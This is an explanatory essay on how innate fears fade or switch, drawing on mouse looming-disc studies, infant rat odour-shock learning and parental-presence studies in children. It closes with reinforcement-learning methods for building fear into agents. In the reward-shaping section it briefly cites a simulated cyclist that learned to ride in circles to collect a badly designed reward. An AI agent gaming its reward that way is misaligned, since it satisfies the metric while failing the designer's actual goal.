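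The mice trained in one of two arenas, one with patterns on the walls and the other with bare walls and bubble wrap on the floor. Nine mice tested in the arena where they had trained froze in 29.6 per cent of trials, and nine tested in the other arena froze in 89.0 per cent. In the other arena, fear returned almost to the level of untrained mice, as model B predicts.

The effect was also reversible. When the researchers moved mice from the training arena to the other arena, freezing rose from 33.2 to 79.8 per cent, and it fell to 29.6 per cent when the mice went back some days later. The innate fear must have survived the training, because it returned without any new experience of harm.

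| | Conway and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Disc that expands overhead | Small disc that crosses overhead |
| Training | Six days | About nine minutes |
| Fear in a new place | Stayed low | Returned almost fully |
| Longest delay tested in the familiar place | Three weeks, still reduced | One week, still reduced |

The experiments differ in so many ways that either result could hold only under its own conditions. Brief training may produce an inhibition tied to the training place, while days of training produce a change that applies everywhere. Alternatively, mice may respond differently to an approaching predator than to a passing one. Testing mice in a new place after six days of crossing discs, or after nine minutes of looming discs, would help to separate these explanations.

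The way animals get used to harmless threats also varies in other species. Lenzi and colleagues note that pied flycatchers, which mob owls by calling and flying at them, get used to a dummy owl in one location but mob it again in a new one. Mongolian gerbils instead get used to a type of visual stimulus, whatever the location. Evans and colleagues suspected in 2019 that no single mechanism explains how animals stop fleeing from harmless threats.

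### What one shock brings back

Conway's results seem to favour model A, but another experiment is hard for that model to explain. After the six days of training, ten mice received one session in which a series of looming discs ended with a two-second foot shock. The next day they froze at the disc again, though they didn't shelter more. The researchers repeated the procedure with a disc that darkened without expanding. Mice reared up at this disc at first, which showed that they had noticed it, but they had never been afraid of it, and one pairing with a shock did not change that.

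Under model A, both discs should have had a value near zero by the time of the shock. With α at 0.3, one shock should have lowered both values to about −0.3, and the mice should have feared the discs equally. Conway and colleagues conclude that a memory of the original fear survived and let the mice relearn it quickly.

An inborn bias would also explain the difference. Mice may have a higher learning rate for looming discs paired with pain, as monkeys seem to for snakes. If so, the original fear could have disappeared completely and still been easy to relearn. Pied flycatchers may have a similar bias. *The functional organization of anti-predator behaviour in the pied flycatcher* reports that five methods failed to make the birds mob neutral or unfamiliar objects.

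The relearned fear also depended on different parts of the brain. In six mice, activity in the deep superior colliculus rose in response to the disc before training but hardly rose afterwards. This activity did not recover after the shock, although the freezing did. The periaqueductal gray showed the same pattern. Another measure of activity, based on a protein that cells produce after firing, recovered overall in these regions, so they may still have contributed to the relearned fear.

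Conway and colleagues found cells in the ventral hippocampus that were active the first time mice saw the disc. Silencing these cells with light did not affect the innate fear. After the disc had been followed by a shock, silencing the same cells stopped the mice from freezing at it. The mice froze again 90 seconds later, with the light off. The paper's title attributes both extinction and relearning to the hippocampus, but the silencing experiments support only the claim about relearning. The researchers silenced the cells during tests, not during the six days of training, and silencing them after training did not bring the fear back.

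### Habituation or extinction

Extinction of a conditioned fear requires an earlier pairing of the stimulus with harm, which habituation does not. For an innate fear, both procedures consist of showing the stimulus repeatedly without harm. The processes still differ, because in extinction the animal predicts harm and learns from its absence, whereas habituation can occur through repetition alone, without any prediction.

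Conway and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that their mice had not merely habituated. Some cells in the superior colliculus still responded to the disc after training. The mice could still learn that the disc predicted a shock, so they must have seen it. And a shock by itself did not restore the mice's response to the disc, although an unrelated startling event usually restores a habituated response.

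The first two reasons show that the mice still detected the disc, but they could have habituated to it anyway, just as a person can hear a train without being startled by it. The third reason is better, but the researchers tested the mice a day after the shock, and the restoring effect of a startling event may not last that long.

Qi and colleagues call the change in their mice habituation, even though it depended on place, as extinction often does. They discuss a theory by Allan Wagner, co-author of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, that can explain this dependence on place without any prediction of harm. The animal learns that the disc tends to appear in a particular arena. When it returns there, it expects the disc and responds to it less strongly. In a new arena it doesn't expect the disc, so the full response returns. In this theory, the animal predicts which event will come, much as Tolman's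 animals did when they explored without reward.

Qi and colleagues say that their results fit Wagner's theory but don't establish it. They suggest putting trained mice back in the training arena without discs before testing them. Under Wagner's theory, the mice should stop expecting the disc there, and their fear should return. If they had learned that the disc is harmless there, time in the arena without discs would give them no reason to unlearn it.

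### Where the brain stores the change

The most detailed evidence about the mechanism comes from Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, in *Overwriting an instinct* (2025). They adapted Lenzi's procedure, using a barrier and looming discs of increasing contrast, and silenced different parts of the brain at different times. These included a group of visual areas in the cortex, beyond the region that first receives signals from the eyes. They also silenced the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small area deep in the brain that receives input from the eyes and can block escape by inhibiting the superior colliculus.

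| What the researchers silenced | When | What the mice did |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual cortex | Before any training | Fled as usual |
| Higher visual cortex | During training | Kept fleeing afterwards |
| Higher visual cortex | After training | Still suppressed their escape |
| Fibres from this cortex to the vLGN | During training | Kept fleeing afterwards |
| Fibres from this cortex to the superior colliculus | During training | Learned normally |
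| vLGN | After training | Fled again |

The higher visual cortex is therefore necessary for learning to suppress the escape, but not for the escape itself or for keeping it suppressed later. The lasting change must be somewhere else, and the last row of the table suggests it is in the vLGN.

That row is not enough by itself, because the vLGN might restrain escape in all mice, trained or not, and silencing it could then make any mouse more likely to flee. Mederos and colleagues therefore looked at the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual cortex. Activating only these cells made six untrained mice less likely to flee, and destroying them before training impaired the learning. Destroying the more numerous cells that receive input from the primary visual cortex did not impair it.

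Recordings showed that as the mice learned, most of the vLGN cells that the higher visual cortex excites came to respond more strongly to the disc. The increase remained when the researchers switched off the input from the cortex, so it was not simply the result of a stronger signal from the cortex. Mice whose vLGN responses increased earlier also learned sooner.

The change seems to occur at the connections between cells within the vLGN:

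1. Before training, other cells inhibit the vLGN cells that could block the escape. When the disc appears, the superior colliculus is free to trigger flight.
2. During training, the disc and the input from the visual cortex together activate the blocking cells, which release endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals.
3. The endocannabinoids reach the nerve endings that inhibit the blocking cells and make them release less of their inhibitory transmitter. This reduction lasts.
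4. When the disc next appears, the blocking cells respond more strongly, inhibit the superior colliculus and prevent the escape.

Experiments with drugs support this sequence. Mice kept fleeing after training if the researchers had first blocked either the production of endocannabinoids or their receptors in the vLGN. A drug that activates the receptors produced a lasting reduction in escape without any training. In slices of brain from trained mice, the blocking cells received inhibitory signals less often than in untrained mice, but each signal was as large as before, as would be expected if the nerve endings released their transmitter less readily.

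The results favour a version of model B in which the mouse keeps its drive to flee but learns to suppress it. Silencing the vLGN brought the escapes back immediately, and they stopped again when the light went off. If training had erased the innate fear, silencing the vLGN should have had little effect.

In the original model B, the learned inhibition was tied to a place, but it might not be. Mederos and colleagues did not test their mice in a new arena, and the vLGN cells might respond to a looming disc wherever the mouse sees it. If so, fear would stay low in a new place even though the innate drive was intact. This may have happened in Conway's mice, with the vLGN still inhibiting the superior colliculus in the unfamiliar room. Testing in a new place can therefore show that an innate fear has survived, as it did for Qi and colleagues, but if fear stays low there, it may have been erased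 or may still be suppressed.

### The amygdala and dopamine

Extinction of a conditioned fear depends on dopamine neurons, and the basolateral amygdala is a likely site for part of the learning. The results from the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN) suggest that an innate fear can fade through learning outside the amygdala. The lasting change occurs in the vLGN, which receives signals directly from the eye, and input from the visual cortex drives that change.

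In The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*, Newton Sabino Canteras, an anatomist at the University of São Paulo who was not involved in the study, calls the location of this plasticity quite surprising. Researchers usually associate fear memory with regions such as the amygdala, hippocampus and prefrontal cortex.

Mederos and colleagues showed that learning needs the path from the visual cortex to the vLGN, but they did not silence the amygdala or dopamine signaling, so learning may depend on other paths as well. They expect the vLGN to belong to a larger network with the amygdala and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. Extinction of conditioned fear also requires endocannabinoids, so the two kinds of learning may share some chemistry even if they use different circuits.

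Reinforcement learning could still explain the change in the vLGN, because a prediction error could drive that change whichever cells compute the error. The visual cortex might send a strong signal when the mouse expects harm and none comes, and a weaker one as the mouse learns that the disc is harmless, but no one has shown that it does. The known mechanism requires only the disc, activity in the cortex and repetition, so it is equally consistent with habituation.

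One way to test whether the mouse learns from the absence of expected harm would be to record dopamine neurons while an innate fear fades. If it does, some of these neurons should fire more after the first harmless discs than after later ones, as they do when a shock fails to follow a feared tone.

Another test could use a safety signal, which can protect a learned fear from extinction. Suppose a mouse has learned that a light signals safety, and the light has a value of +0.8. If the light and a looming disc of value −0.8 appear together, the mouse predicts 0. When no harm follows, the prediction error is zero, and the mouse should be as afraid of the disc afterwards as it was before. If the fear fades through repetition alone, it should fade whether or not the light is on.

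## How age and the caregiver's presence change what infants learn from pain

In the fear-conditioning experiments described so far, pain makes an animal fear whatever came before it. But a rat pup less than about ten days old that smells an odour while receiving a mild shock comes to prefer the odour. After about day 10, the same training teaches pups to avoid it. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* (Bisaz and Sullivan, 2012) reviews the research on this change.

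### Training a pup with an odour

Rat pups can't see or hear until they are about two weeks old, so they find their mother by smell. Researchers therefore train them with a new odour, such as peppermint, and give a 0.5-milliamp shock while the pup smells it. Control pups receive the odour and the shock at separate times, or the odour alone. The next day, the researchers test whether each pup moves towards the odour or away from it.

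Young pups treat an odour paired with shock much like their mother's own smell. NEJM Clinician describes a study in which pups didn't try to nurse from a mother whose smell the researchers had washed off. After learning a new odour paired with either shock or gentle stroking, pups approached it both in a maze and on the mother.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this preference if the shock counts as a punishment, because each pairing would lower the odour's value. Either a mild shock isn't a punishment for a young pup, or the pup learns from punishment in some other way.

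### Why a pup might approach what hurts

Sullivan, Landers and colleagues (2000), in *Good memories of bad events in infancy*, proposed that natural selection would favour attachment whatever the quality of care, because a helpless newborn that doesn't attach to its caregiver is less likely to survive, even if the caregiver is abusive.

Ordinary life in the nest supports this idea. A mother rat often steps on her pups as she comes and goes. Her smell also changes with her diet, so the pups must keep learning it. A pup that learned to avoid every odour it smelled while in pain might soon avoid its mother and starve. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* mentions the possibility that pain could even be a sign that the mother has arrived. At about day 10, pups begin to walk and leave the nest, and pain outside it is more likely to mean danger.

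This explanation fits the timing well, but it is an inference about the past. Bisaz and Sullivan cite similar preferences for stimuli paired with pain in puppies, infant primates and chicks. Chicks walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so their preference would have to come from the need to follow the mother, not from confinement to a nest.

### What the young brain does with the shock

Young pups do feel the shock. Bisaz and Sullivan report that the preference is not due to a failure to detect pain or to a different pain threshold.

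Young pups seem to learn to approach the odour because the shock activates the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that supplies norepinephrine to the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell. A one-second stroke or shock makes these cells fire for 20 to 30 seconds in young pups, but only for milliseconds in adults. The long response releases a lot of norepinephrine into the olfactory bulb while the bulb is responding to the odour, and this combination strengthens the bulb's later response to that odour.

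Researchers created a preference for an odour by putting norepinephrine into a pup's olfactory bulb while it smelled the odour, with no shock or stroking. Blocking norepinephrine receptors there prevented pups from learning a preference. Stroking, shocks and puffs of air all excite the locus coeruleus, so its signal resembles an unsigned prediction error. But these experiments don't show whether the response shrinks once the pup expects the event.

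The amygdala takes no part in this learning. *Social Regulation of Negative Valence Systems During Development* (Hu, Packard and Opendak, 2022) reports that inhibiting it before day 10 has no effect on what pups learn. Bisaz and Sullivan suggest that the connections from the cortex to the basolateral amygdala don't yet change normally with experience, perhaps because inhibition within the amygdala develops slowly. They consider this more likely than researchers' first assumption, that the amygdala was simply too immature. After day 10, silencing the amygdala during training prevents pups from learning to avoid the odour.

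### Corticosterone

Corticosterone, the rat's counterpart of human cortisol, is a stress hormone from the adrenal glands. It stays low during a pup's first days, and most brief stresses, including a mild shock, don't raise it. Pain begins to raise it around day 10, when pups also start to learn aversions.

The timing alone would be weak evidence that corticosterone causes the switch, because a 12-day-old pup differs from an 8-day-old in many ways. Moriceau, Wilson and colleagues (2006) tested the hormone directly in *Dual Circuitry for Odor–Shock Conditioning during Infancy* and found that it switches pups between attraction and fear by acting through the amygdala. If young pups receive corticosterone just before training, their amygdala becomes active and they learn to avoid the odour. *Enduring neurobehavioral effects of early life trauma mediated through learning and corticosterone* reports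 that lowering the hormone in older pups restores the preference. Drugs that act on corticosterone receptors within the amygdala are enough to change what pups learn.

Corticosterone can turn threat learning on or off in rat pups for only a few days. *Developmental transitions in amygdala PKC isoforms and AMPA receptor expression* reports that adding corticosterone turned this learning on at day 8, and reducing the hormone turned it off at day 12. By day 16, changing the hormone no longer had either effect. Corticosterone still influences how well older rats learn and remember, but they can learn a fear without a surge of it.

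Innate fear seems to follow a similar timetable. Pups begin to show fear of predators' odours at around day 10, and Bisaz and Sullivan cite evidence that rising corticosterone helps to produce this response too. This makes it a good candidate for an innate fear that appears through maturation. The same hormone may prepare pups both to show an innate fear and to learn new fears just as they start to leave the nest.

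### Dopamine in the infant amygdala

Corticosterone appears to work partly through dopamine. In *Transitions in infant learning are modulated by dopamine within the amygdala*, Barr, Moriceau and colleagues (2009) paired an odour with a shock in three groups of pups: 8-day-olds, 8-day-olds given corticosterone, and 12-day-olds. Control pups received the odour and the shock unpaired. The researchers examined gene activity in the amygdala straight after training and measured dopamine there in small fluid samples.

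| Pups | What they learned about the odour | Dopamine system in the amygdala |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days old | Preference | Less active |
| 8 days old, given corticosterone | Aversion | More active |
| 12 days old | Aversion | More active |

The 8-day-olds given corticosterone are the most informative group because they were as young as the pups that learned a preference but had dopamine activity like that of the older pups. Dopamine activity therefore varied with what the pups learned, not just with their age.

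Barr and colleagues then injected dopamine into the amygdala, which turned the preference into an aversion. Blocking dopamine restored the preference. This is much stronger evidence than the gene activity, which could have been a result of the learning rather than its cause.

Extra dopamine at the time of a shock made the odour aversive. If this dopamine signalled how much better things went than expected, it should have made the odour more attractive. Dopamine in the infant amygdala therefore seems to permit or strengthen learning about threats, as it does in the tail of the adult striatum. The injected dopamine could have raised the learning rate for threats, but it lasted too long to mark the moment when an outcome differed from a prediction.

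### When the mother is there

Pups between about 10 and 15 days old can learn either to avoid or to prefer an odour paired with a shock, depending on whether their mother is present. In 2006 Stephanie Moriceau and Regina Sullivan trained pups of this age either alone or with their mother in the chamber. They anaesthetised the mother so that she couldn't comfort the pup or react to the shock. The next day, pups trained alone avoided the odour, while those trained with their mother preferred it.

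*Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture*, a 2026 paper, summarises research in which training activated the amygdala in pups that were alone but not in those with their mother. Her presence also lowered the pups' corticosterone. When the researchers put corticosterone into the amygdala of pups that were with their mother, the pups learned to avoid the odour after all. Her presence must therefore prevent this learning at least partly by keeping the hormone from acting in the amygdala.

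The mother's smell alone can do this. *Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma* describes how the signal travels from the pup's nose to the hypothalamus, which then stops triggering the release of corticosterone. Without corticosterone, the basolateral amygdala stays inactive. Hu and colleagues report that the mother's presence also prevents dopamine release in the basolateral amygdala during a threat. A pup of this age can therefore keep learning to approach its mother at the nest while learning to avoid dangers elsewhere.

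Low activity in the amygdala explains why these pups don't learn an aversion, but not why they learn a preference. By this age, the locus coeruleus has mostly lost the long response through which younger pups learn to approach. So the mother's presence must also bring back some form of approach learning, either by restoring that response or in another way.

### Rough care

Frequent rough handling can end the early period of preference learning too soon. Researchers cause this handling by giving a mother too little bedding to build a proper nest. She keeps rebuilding the nest, tramples her pups, handles them roughly and nurses them less. The pups' resting level of corticosterone rises, and at day 7 they learn to avoid an odour paired with a shock, as if they were several days older. Blocking the hormone's effects before training restores the preference.

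Bisaz and Sullivan report that pups still learned a preference after two half-hour sessions of rough treatment by a stressed mother. After three to five days with such a mother, the pups' corticosterone stayed high and they learned aversions.

Repeated pain can also do harm when the mother is present but doesn't cause it. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which pups received shocks from day 8 to day 12, either alone or beside an anaesthetised mother. Only the pups shocked beside their mother later showed problems with the amygdala and social behaviour. *Bidirectional Control of Infant Rat Social Behavior via Dopaminergic Innervation* found that harsh care and shocks beside the mother both raised dopamine in the basolateral amygdala. According to NYU Langone's account of this research, pups raised in the stressful nests spent at least 90 per cent less time near their mothers, and over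 30 per cent less time near other pups, than pups raised outside those nests.

Dopamine in the amygdala helped cause the social problems that followed early adversity. Blocking it there restored normal social behaviour in affected pups. Exciting the dopamine fibres from the ventral tegmental area to the basolateral amygdala made normally raised 14-day-old pups less willing to approach others. After adversity, the mother's presence also no longer prevented threat learning in the amygdala.

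What a rat pup learns from early shocks can last into adulthood. Rats that had received paired odours and shocks in infancy later showed more signs resembling depression, such as changed behaviour in a forced swim test. Smelling the same odour again brought their amygdala activity and their behaviour in the swim and social tests back to the level of control rats. The odour still seemed to comfort them, although as adults they would have learned to fear a new odour paired with shock.

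### A mother's own fear

A mother can also teach her pups what to fear. In *Intergenerational transmission of emotional trauma through amygdala-dependent mother-to-infant transfer of specific fear*, Debiec and Sullivan (2014) used mothers that had learned to fear an odour. When pups experienced the odour together with their mother's fear response, they learned to fear it too. This happened throughout infancy, so pups can apparently learn to fear an odour from a frightened mother even at an age when pairing it with a mild shock would make them prefer it.

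The mother's fear raised the pups' corticosterone and activated their amygdala. When the researchers suppressed the amygdala or prevented the pups' stress response, the pups did not learn the fear. A calm or unconscious mother instead keeps corticosterone down, so a mother's effect on learning depends on her state.

Like the monkeys that learned to fear snakes by watching a terrified monkey, these pups learned without being hurt by the thing they came to fear. For a pup in the nest, a mother's alarm may also be a better sign of danger than mild pain, which she often causes herself. Jacek Debiec said in the University of Michigan Depression Center's *Learning the smell of fear* that memories passed on this way last a long time, whereas other infant learning fades quickly without repetition.

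### Whether the reward or the learning changes

The same shock can thus teach a pup to approach an odour or to avoid it. This may be because the reward function changes, so that a mild shock counts as good for a newborn and bad for an older pup. Or the shock may count as bad at both ages, but how punishment affects learning changes.

Both readings can give the same learning curve. Suppose a shock is worth +1 to a young pup, and α is 0.3. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the value of the odour rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.657 over three pairings. Now suppose the shock is worth −1, but the young brain responds only to how strong an event is and not to whether it is good or bad. The learning rule would then be

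V becomes V + α(|r| − V)

and the value would rise by exactly the same steps. Watching pups approach the odour can't distinguish these explanations, so the evidence has to come from what changes the lesson.

| Age | Event paired with the odour | Conditions | What the pups learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 10 | Mild shock | Alone | Preference |
| Before day 10 | Mild shock | Alone, with added corticosterone | Aversion |
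| Days 10 to 15 | Mild shock | Alone | Aversion |
| Days 10 to 15 | Mild shock | With the mother | Preference |
| Days 10 to 15 | Mild shock | With the mother, corticosterone in the amygdala | Aversion |
| Days 7 and 12 | Illness | Not nursing | Aversion |
| Days 7 and 12 | Illness | Nursing | Preference |
| Day 23 | Illness | Not nursing | Aversion |
| Day 23 | Illness | Nursing | Nothing measurable |

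The corticosterone experiments support the reading in which the route changes. In the study that NEJM Clinician describes, the hormone made pups avoid an odour paired with shock but not one paired with stroking. The young brain must therefore already register a difference between the two events, even though both normally teach pups to approach the paired odour. One could still argue for the other reading, that corticosterone changes only how bad pain is.

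The mother's effect is also easier to explain by a change in the route than by her presence adding a reward that outweighs the shock. If the shock were worth −0.5 and her presence +1, the total would be +0.5 and the pup should learn a preference. But corticosterone in the amygdala produced an aversion while she was still there, so her presence is not enough to make the total positive. The dopamine injections also support a change in the route, because they changed what the pups learned by acting inside the amygdala, after the pain signal had entered the brain.

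This evidence isn't decisive, because the amygdala may help make an event unpleasant. Some amygdala neurons in adult mice respond to unpleasant events without any training. If the same is true of pups, silencing the amygdala could weaken the punishment as well as prevent the learning.

Pups also seem to learn by a different rule from adults. An adult rat learns more slowly about an odour it has often smelled before training, and it has more trouble linking an odour with a reward if the two were earlier presented at unrelated times. Bisaz and Sullivan report that both kinds of earlier exposure can improve odour learning in infant rats. Changing the shock's value from −1 to +1 wouldn't explain either result.

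The illness experiments fit a change in reward better. *Development switch in neural circuitry underlying odor-malaise learning* paired a peppermint odour with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Pups learned to avoid the odour as early as day 7, but 7- and 12-day-olds that were nursing during the pairing came to prefer it. Milk and contact with the mother may have outweighed the illness. At day 23, nursing only prevented the aversion, as it would if the reward and the illness roughly cancelled out. The amygdala became more active with the aversion only at day 23, so younger pups must have another way to learn what to avoid.

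The central finding also doesn't extend to strong shocks. *From circuits to behavior* notes that pups in their first week can learn avoidance from a strong shock as well as from illness. Shocks above 1 milliamp, more than twice the usual strength, readily produce an aversion. Young pups can therefore learn from harm. They may treat mild pain as good and severe pain as bad, or severe pain may reach a learning system that mild pain doesn't.

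For mild shocks, I think a change in the route is the better explanation. A more direct test would measure how hard 10- to 15-day-old pups try to escape the shock with and without their mother. If they try equally hard either way but learn opposite lessons, her presence has changed the learning and not how bad the shock is. A modeller could still write one fixed reward function with age, hormones and the mother's presence as inputs, but it would describe the change without explaining how the brain produces it.

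### From rat pups to children

Tottenham, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Parental presence switches avoidance to attraction learning in children*, tested whether the mother's effect also occurs in people. Young children learned that one shape came with an unpleasant sound and another with silence, some of them with a parent present. In the test that followed, described in Nursery World's *What research tells us (the science bit)*, the children chose between two doors marked with the shapes. Those who had learned without a parent consistently chose the silent shape, while those who had learned with a parent showed a "modest, yet significant" preference for the shape paired with the sound.

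*Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology* calls this a replication of the rat result, which is too strong. The children's choice resembles the pups' choice, but the children heard an unpleasant sound while the pups received a shock, and the children may have picked the door out of curiosity as much as liking. A parent's presence makes children more willing to explore, so a child might choose the door to find out more about a sound it still disliked. In that case the parent would have changed how the child acted on the sound's negative value without changing the value itself.

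The evidence that the same brain mechanism operates in children is even weaker. In *The effects of parental presence on amygdala and mPFC activation*, Abramson, Callaghan and colleagues (2024) scanned young people during fear conditioning, and PsyPost reports that fear-related activity was weaker when a parent was present. Abramson and colleagues call the study exploratory, and a scan can't show that lower amygdala activity changed what a child learned.

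Children can also learn fears by watching their mothers, but the role of attachment is less clear than in rats. Reynolds (2025), in *The Role of Caregiver Attachment in Vicarious Fear Learning in Children*, found that when mothers showed fear of an animal, the quality of primary-school children's attachment to them was related to how much the children avoided the animal, but had no significant effect on how frightening they believed it to be. Attachment made no difference when strangers showed the fear instead.

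None of these studies tests whether human babies go through a stage like a rat's first nine days. Opendak and Sullivan (2016), in *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment produces distinctive infant trauma processing*, cite suggestions, based on babies' responses to frightened faces, that the human amygdala begins to function at six or seven months. They add that fear of heights and separation anxiety appear at about the same age. But babies' wariness of heights depends heavily on practice at moving around, so its timing is weak evidence of when the amygdala starts to work.

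Human newborns also use all their senses to recognise a caregiver, whereas learning in young pups depends on a special response in the smell system. A human version of the experiment would need babies younger than about six months, an unpleasant but harmless event, and a measure of liking that doesn't require crawling.

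## Inborn reward and learned value in artificial agents

Researchers had to infer whether a shock's worth to rat pups had changed or only its effect on their learning. The designer of an artificial agent, a program that chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow, can check this directly, having written the reward function and set the starting values. To make the agent wary of something, the designer can build the fear into the reward function, a starting value or a fixed rule that overrides the agent's actions.

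Suppose a robot carries parcels through a building. The quick route crosses the landing at the top of a staircase and earns a reward of 1, while the long route earns 0.5. The designer worries about falls and subtracts 0.72 whenever the robot steps onto the landing. The quick route is now worth 0.28, even after a thousand safe crossings. Under this reward function, the robot is correct to prefer the long route.

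If the designer instead gives the landing a starting value of −0.8 and puts no penalty in the reward function, each safe crossing produces a positive prediction error and the fear fades, as in the first of the two models of innate fear described earlier. With a fixed rule that stops the motors whenever the camera detects the landing, the robot could learn that the landing is safe but would still stop.

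### Penalties that cancel out

Some penalties in a reward function do not change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. They let the designer give every situation a number called its potential, Φ. The extra reward for moving from one situation to the next is

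F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

This has the same form as the last two terms of the temporal-difference error, with Φ in place of V. Suppose the landing has a potential of −0.8, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Stepping onto the landing earns 0.9 × (−0.8) − 0 = −0.72, the same penalty as before. But stepping off it earns 0 − (−0.8) = +0.8, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 when discounted back one step. The two cancel, so the quick route is still better.

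The same cancellation happens on any route, because each later situation's potential is added once and subtracted once. Only the starting point's potential is left, and it is the same for every route. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, may make the wrong behaviour best unless the designer knows more about the task. The paper traces some well-known failures to added rewards of the wrong kind. In one, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

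### Why a starting value is a special kind of penalty

Wiewiora (2011; first published in 2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a potential has the same effect as a set of starting values. The proof compares two agents that go through the same experiences and store Q-values, which are the predicted future rewards for taking a particular action in a particular situation. One agent receives the extra reward F, while the other receives no extra reward but starts with its Q-values raised or lowered by the potential of each situation.

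The first agent's prediction error is

r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now) + γ × best Q(next) − Q(now)

The second agent's error has no separate Φ terms, but its Q-values already contain them, so its error is the same. Both agents therefore change their Q-values by the same amount on the first step and, by the same reasoning, on every later step. They also make the same choices, because the usual rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between Q-values, and adding −0.8 to the Q-value of every action available on the landing does not change those differences.

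A permanent penalty in the reward function can affect behaviour just as a fading starting value does, if the agent gets the penalty back on leaving. The distinction between fears that experience can remove and fears that it can't therefore doesn't exactly match the distinction between values and rewards. An observer couldn't tell from behaviour alone which of the two agents had the penalty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to all the changes in reward that leave the best behaviour the same, which limits what anyone can infer about a reward function by watching an agent.

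When a potential serves as a fear, the fear is attached to a situation rather than to the action that leads there, so neither agent hesitates before its first visit unless it can look a step ahead. Wiewiora cites results showing that starting values that are too low can make the time an agent needs to first find its goal grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions. High starting values avoid this where actions have predictable results, because the actions the agent tries turn out worse than expected and it keeps trying others until it finds the goal.

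The equivalence also depends on conditions that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls unrealistically strict. The proof assumes that the agent can store each Q-value separately. In a neural network, learning about one situation shifts the values of others, so a carefully chosen starting value may be overwritten before the agent reaches the situation it was meant for. Even when the agent can store Q-values separately, a good potential may not help by itself. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that whether agents in a simple grid world could exploit a perfect potential depended entirely on their starting Q-values.

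### Letting evolution write the reward function

Animals' reward functions evolved rather than being designed, and researchers have simulated how this might happen. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman described a grid world with food, predators and simulated creatures that inherited two neural networks. One network, which stayed fixed for life, scored how good the creature's current situation was. The other chose the creature's movements and learned to repeat those that raised the score. Ackley and Littman supplied no reward of their own, but creatures whose inherited scores led them to learn useful behaviour left more offspring.

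Populations with both evolution and learning did better than those with only one. In a long-lived population, selection at first preserved the genes for an inborn reward, which scored food as good. Later it preserved the genes for an inborn response, which made creatures approach food from birth.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked in 2009 which reward function is best for an agent with a limited lifetime. Their agent lived in a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness depended only on how much time it spent not hungry, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. They let an agent learn under each of many reward functions and measured its fitness. The best functions gave a lower reward for being both hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry, although thirst in itself did not reduce fitness. An agent with unlimited time could have learned for itself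 that drinking leads to eating. By the same reasoning, evolution might build in a dislike of something harmless if the dislike helps a short-lived animal learn in time.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) was the first well-known attempt to give a modern learning agent something like fear. It addresses forgetting in deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that learn Q-values from a store of recent experiences. Once such an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of the catastrophe gradually drop out of the store. The network's values then drift, and the agent repeats the catastrophe. A large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty drops out of the store along with those examples.

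Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Its examples come from two permanent stores. Whenever the agent has a catastrophe, the last few situations before it go into the danger store, and earlier ones go into the safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each. The Q-network then learns towards the target

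r + best Q(next) − λF(next)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. (Their formula leaves out the discount factor.) What counts as a catastrophe is inborn in this design, because the researchers label it. The danger of the situations leading up to it is learned.

In a test called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but dies if it steps over the top. An ordinary deep Q-network soon learned to stop short of the top, but later began always moving uphill. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing task, a fear model that detected danger only five moves ahead sometimes failed because the pole was by then certain to fall, and a model that looked 20 moves ahead worked better.

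The results on three Atari games were more mixed. The agents with the fear term scored higher in all three. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as the ordinary agents. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with the fear term learned to cross. So the fear term sometimes helped by speeding up learning rather than by making the agent safer.

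The penalty λF does not cancel out, because the agent gets nothing back when it leaves a dangerous situation. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best behaviour enters danger with probability at most ε, the agent loses at most λε in average reward. If ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 with λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games. With the same ε and λ at 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the limit is 0.4, a large part of the whole range. The guarantee is useful only when the best behaviour hardly ever enters danger.

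### Instinct networks

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, built the fear into a separate network that can override the agent's choices. At each step the main network proposes an action, and the instinct network proposes another along with a number m between 0 and 1:

final action = m × main action + (1 − m) × instinct action

When m is 1, the main network fully controls the agent, and when m is 0, the instinct network does. Grbic and Risi trained the instinct network on one task, in a simulator where collisions did no real harm. They then combined it with an untrained main network that had to learn new tasks.

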